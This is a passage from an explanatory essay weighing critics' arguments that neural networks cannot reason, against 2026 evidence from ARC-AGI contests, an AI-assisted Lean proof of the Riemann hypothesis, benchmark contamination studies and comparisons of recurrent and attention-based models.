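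The contest entries work in a similar way. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that scored 87.22% on the ARC-AGI-2 public leaderboard. It runs several copies of a language model with 176 billion weights. Each copy writes programs that might transform the grids and tests them on the examples, and another step inspects and revises the answers. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, the copies keep files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and useful scripts. Frieder improved the model beforehand with reinforcement learning, but did not train it on the test games, and attributes the score to the combination of many such design choices.

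### What the critics predicted

In *Future of AI Research* (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% of survey respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to lead to artificial general intelligence. Of the 475 respondents, 67% were academics and 19% were from companies (*Teun van der Weij's Shortform*). More than 60% thought that human-like reasoning would require systems at least half based on symbolic methods (The Decoder, *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*).

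Progress since then has not settled the main prediction. Solving ARC-AGI puzzles is far from doing nearly all the cognitive tasks that people can, and the gains came from reinforcement learning, tools and written reasoning as well as scale. Whether those methods counted as "current approaches" in early 2025 is debatable, since OpenAI had released its first reasoning model in September 2024.

The belief about symbols has held up better in one sense, because the strongest systems write programs and logical rules and then run or check them. But neural networks write these symbols, a skill they learned by gradient descent, whereas many critics expected that people would have to build the symbolic part. Purely symbolic search can also help. *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, by Case and Danger, describes a program with no neural network that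 solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, using 30 seconds of ordinary processor time on each. Combining it with the 2025 winner, a neural system, gave 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, better than either alone.

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, made a broader case that neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence. Jérémie Sublime, a computer scientist in Paris, gave four main reasons:

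- **Fixed inputs and outputs.** A network accepts and produces only the formats its designers chose, and changing them means training it again from scratch.
- **Limited objectives.** Gradient descent needs an error measure with a slope, and many tasks do not have an obvious one.
- **No symbolic learning.** Gradient descent has no place for hard rules or complex structured data.
- **Shrinking returns.** For a given network and problem, each further round of training brings less improvement, until it stops.

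His best example is AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program from 2019. It beat top players after the equivalent of 200 years of practice, but it could initially play only one of the game's three races, on a limited set of maps. A human beginner can easily cope with a new map.

The fixed format has turned out to be a weak limit, because text and images can describe almost any problem. The ARC-AGI-3 games all use the same kind of grid but have different rules, which models learn during play without changing their weights. A model that writes programs can also use other tools through text. Reinforcement learning needs only a score as its objective, and the score does not have to be differentiable. By Sublime's own account, AlphaGo Zero learned Go from wins and losses. Gradient descent has also produced networks that write correct code, even though nobody programmed the rules of the language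 into them.

The argument from shrinking returns relies on a hypothetical function for how far a network's ability extends beyond its training examples. Sublime assumes that this function falls to zero as the number of examples grows. Even if it does, the network could already be very capable by then, just as a student who has nearly mastered a subject gains little from another exercise. Sublime gives no reason to think that improvement stops below the human level, which the argument requires. The argument also covers only a fixed network design, while researchers keep changing their designs.

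### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

ARC-AGI puzzles are new to the solver, but their designers know the answers, whereas nobody knows the answer to an open problem in mathematics. On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Anthropic's Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859.

The hypothesis concerns how closely a certain formula estimates how many primes there are below a given number. Below a trillion, there are about 37.6 billion. If the hypothesis is true, the formula's estimate for a trillion must be within about 1.1 million of the exact count, and the same kind of limit holds however large the number.

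According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search from a simpler setting towards one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof, which also covers a wider family of functions, is about 17 million lines of code long. Reading it at one line per second for eight hours a day would take about 590 days. TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026) calls the proof unreadable to humans.

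People can trust the proof without reading all of it, because Alpöge published it in a formal language that the program Lean can check, step by step, against the axioms and rules of logic. Mathematicians mainly have to confirm that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis. The Lean developers and the group behind Mathlib, Lean's mathematical library, endorsed the proof the next day. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes their announcement, in which they expressed "full confidence" that the proof was correct.

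AI models solved several open problems in mathematics in 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks of points and lines. An OpenAI model also disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture that n points in a plane can form only slightly more than n pairs exactly one unit apart, by finding arrangements with far more. The mathematician Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation".

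The epidemiologist Kucharski, in *Solving maths won’t solve intelligence*, warns against concluding too much from this. Mathematics has exact definitions and answers that a program can check, but most human decisions have neither. His example is the Prussian legal code of 1794, whose more than 17,000 articles were meant to cover every possible case. Judges still met cases it did not cover, and readers had to consult Roman law to understand its undefined terms.

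Kucharski is right that theorem proving is a small part of intelligence. It also suits reinforcement learning unusually well, for the same reason that chess does. Still, finding the proof required new combinations of ideas over a very long argument, which critics since Fodor and Pylyshyn have doubted networks could manage. However, an expert chose the direction, so the proof doesn't show what Claude could have done alone. An earlier attempt gives some idea of that. Anthropic reported that when it asked Claude to resolve the hypothesis, Claude failed but found a new result about the function at the centre of the problem.

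### Whether leaked test questions explain the results

Landgrebe and Smith reply to such evidence that models have often been trained on the test material. Their example is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that uses real problems from public software projects. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after finding that leading models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. The leading models scored over 70% on this test, but about 23% on the newer SWE-bench Pro when that test came out. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the newer test is also harder.

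In one study, commercial models could guess the hidden wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is hard to explain unless the questions were in their training data. A review of 55 studies found no reliable way to detect every kind of leak of test material into training data. A high score on a public test is therefore weak evidence of reasoning.

Flawed tests can also make models look less capable than they are. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench problems that a strong model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected correct solutions.

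Success on hidden tests is much stronger evidence of reasoning. Contest entries for ARC-AGI-2 run without internet access on puzzles that their developers have never seen, and ARC Prize also keeps some of the ARC-AGI-3 games secret. Leaked answers cannot account for Chen's 91.25%, but practice on similar puzzles may account for part of it. The 2025 winners had trained on hundreds of thousands of artificial puzzles. In its review of that contest, ARC Prize (2025) also noted that Google's Gemini 3 used the standard ARC colours in its reasoning although the prompt had given it only numbers. Heavy practice makes a puzzle more familiar than its designers intended, although people practise for tests too.

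No proof of the Riemann hypothesis existed before Alpöge and Claude found one, so Claude could not have memorised it. Claude had read a vast amount of related mathematics, but so had the mathematicians who tried and failed. The objection that answers leaked into the training data therefore cannot support the general claim that these models only repeat what they were trained on.

This evidence counts only partly against Landgrebe and Smith's theory. They distinguish complex systems from logic systems, whose behaviour explicit equations can describe, and deny only that machines can master complex ones. A proof in Lean belongs to the logic systems. To test their theory, researchers would need equally clear successes in messy settings where answers are harder to check, such as running a business or treating patients over many years.

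### What this shows about convolutional and recurrent networks

Fodor and Pylyshyn, Marcus, and Sublime objected to neural networks in general. Transformers' successes therefore count against any argument that no neural network can reason about new problems, but they are weaker evidence about convolutional and recurrent networks.

The systems behind the 2026 results combine a language model with written reasoning, reinforcement learning and tools. The leading models' developers have given no sign that they have abandoned attention. Frieder's entry uses a model from Alibaba's Qwen family, which includes several hybrids of recurrence and attention. The entry's summary mentions only the model's attention layers, so it is unclear how much recurrence contributed.

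None of the other ingredients requires attention. A convolutional LSTM learned to plan in Sokoban through reinforcement learning, and any language model can write out its reasoning or call a program. In 2025, Daniele Paliotta and colleagues trained Mamba models, some of them purely recurrent, to imitate the answers of transformers with one to three billion weights. The Mamba models generated text faster than the transformers, so they could try more solutions to each mathematics problem and solved more problems when time was limited. But they learned their reasoning from transformers, so this result doesn't show that Mamba models can learn to reason as well on their own.

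Hybrids that combine recurrence with attention have done much better. In June 2025, the Chinese company MiniMax released M1, a reasoning model with 456 billion weights and seven layers of linear recurrence for every layer of full attention. After reinforcement learning, it solved 86% of the problems in AIME 2024, a demanding American school mathematics contest. This score put it among the better open models of the time. Four months later, MiniMax went back to full attention for its next model. Its engineers explained that hybrids had matched full attention on standard tests but turned out to be weaker at reasoning that required looking things up in several steps.

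That weakness fits the theory about fixed-size memories, although the difficulty in ARC-AGI is in comparing exact details across the grids, and capacity should not be a problem. Three examples and a test puzzle, including the answer, contain at most eight grids of 900 squares. With ten possible colours per square, that is about 24,000 bits, and a single recurrent layer of Olmo Hybrid has room for 8.8 million. The same layer could in principle store more than 500 complete screens from an ARC-AGI-3 game.

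A proof of 17 million lines is too long for either kind of network to keep in working memory, so any system that writes one has to store most of it in files and look up the parts it needs. This reduces the advantage of attention but does not remove it, because each part may still be thousands of lines long. Nobody has published a test of a purely recurrent or convolutional language model with the same training, tools and computing power as the systems that produced these proofs.
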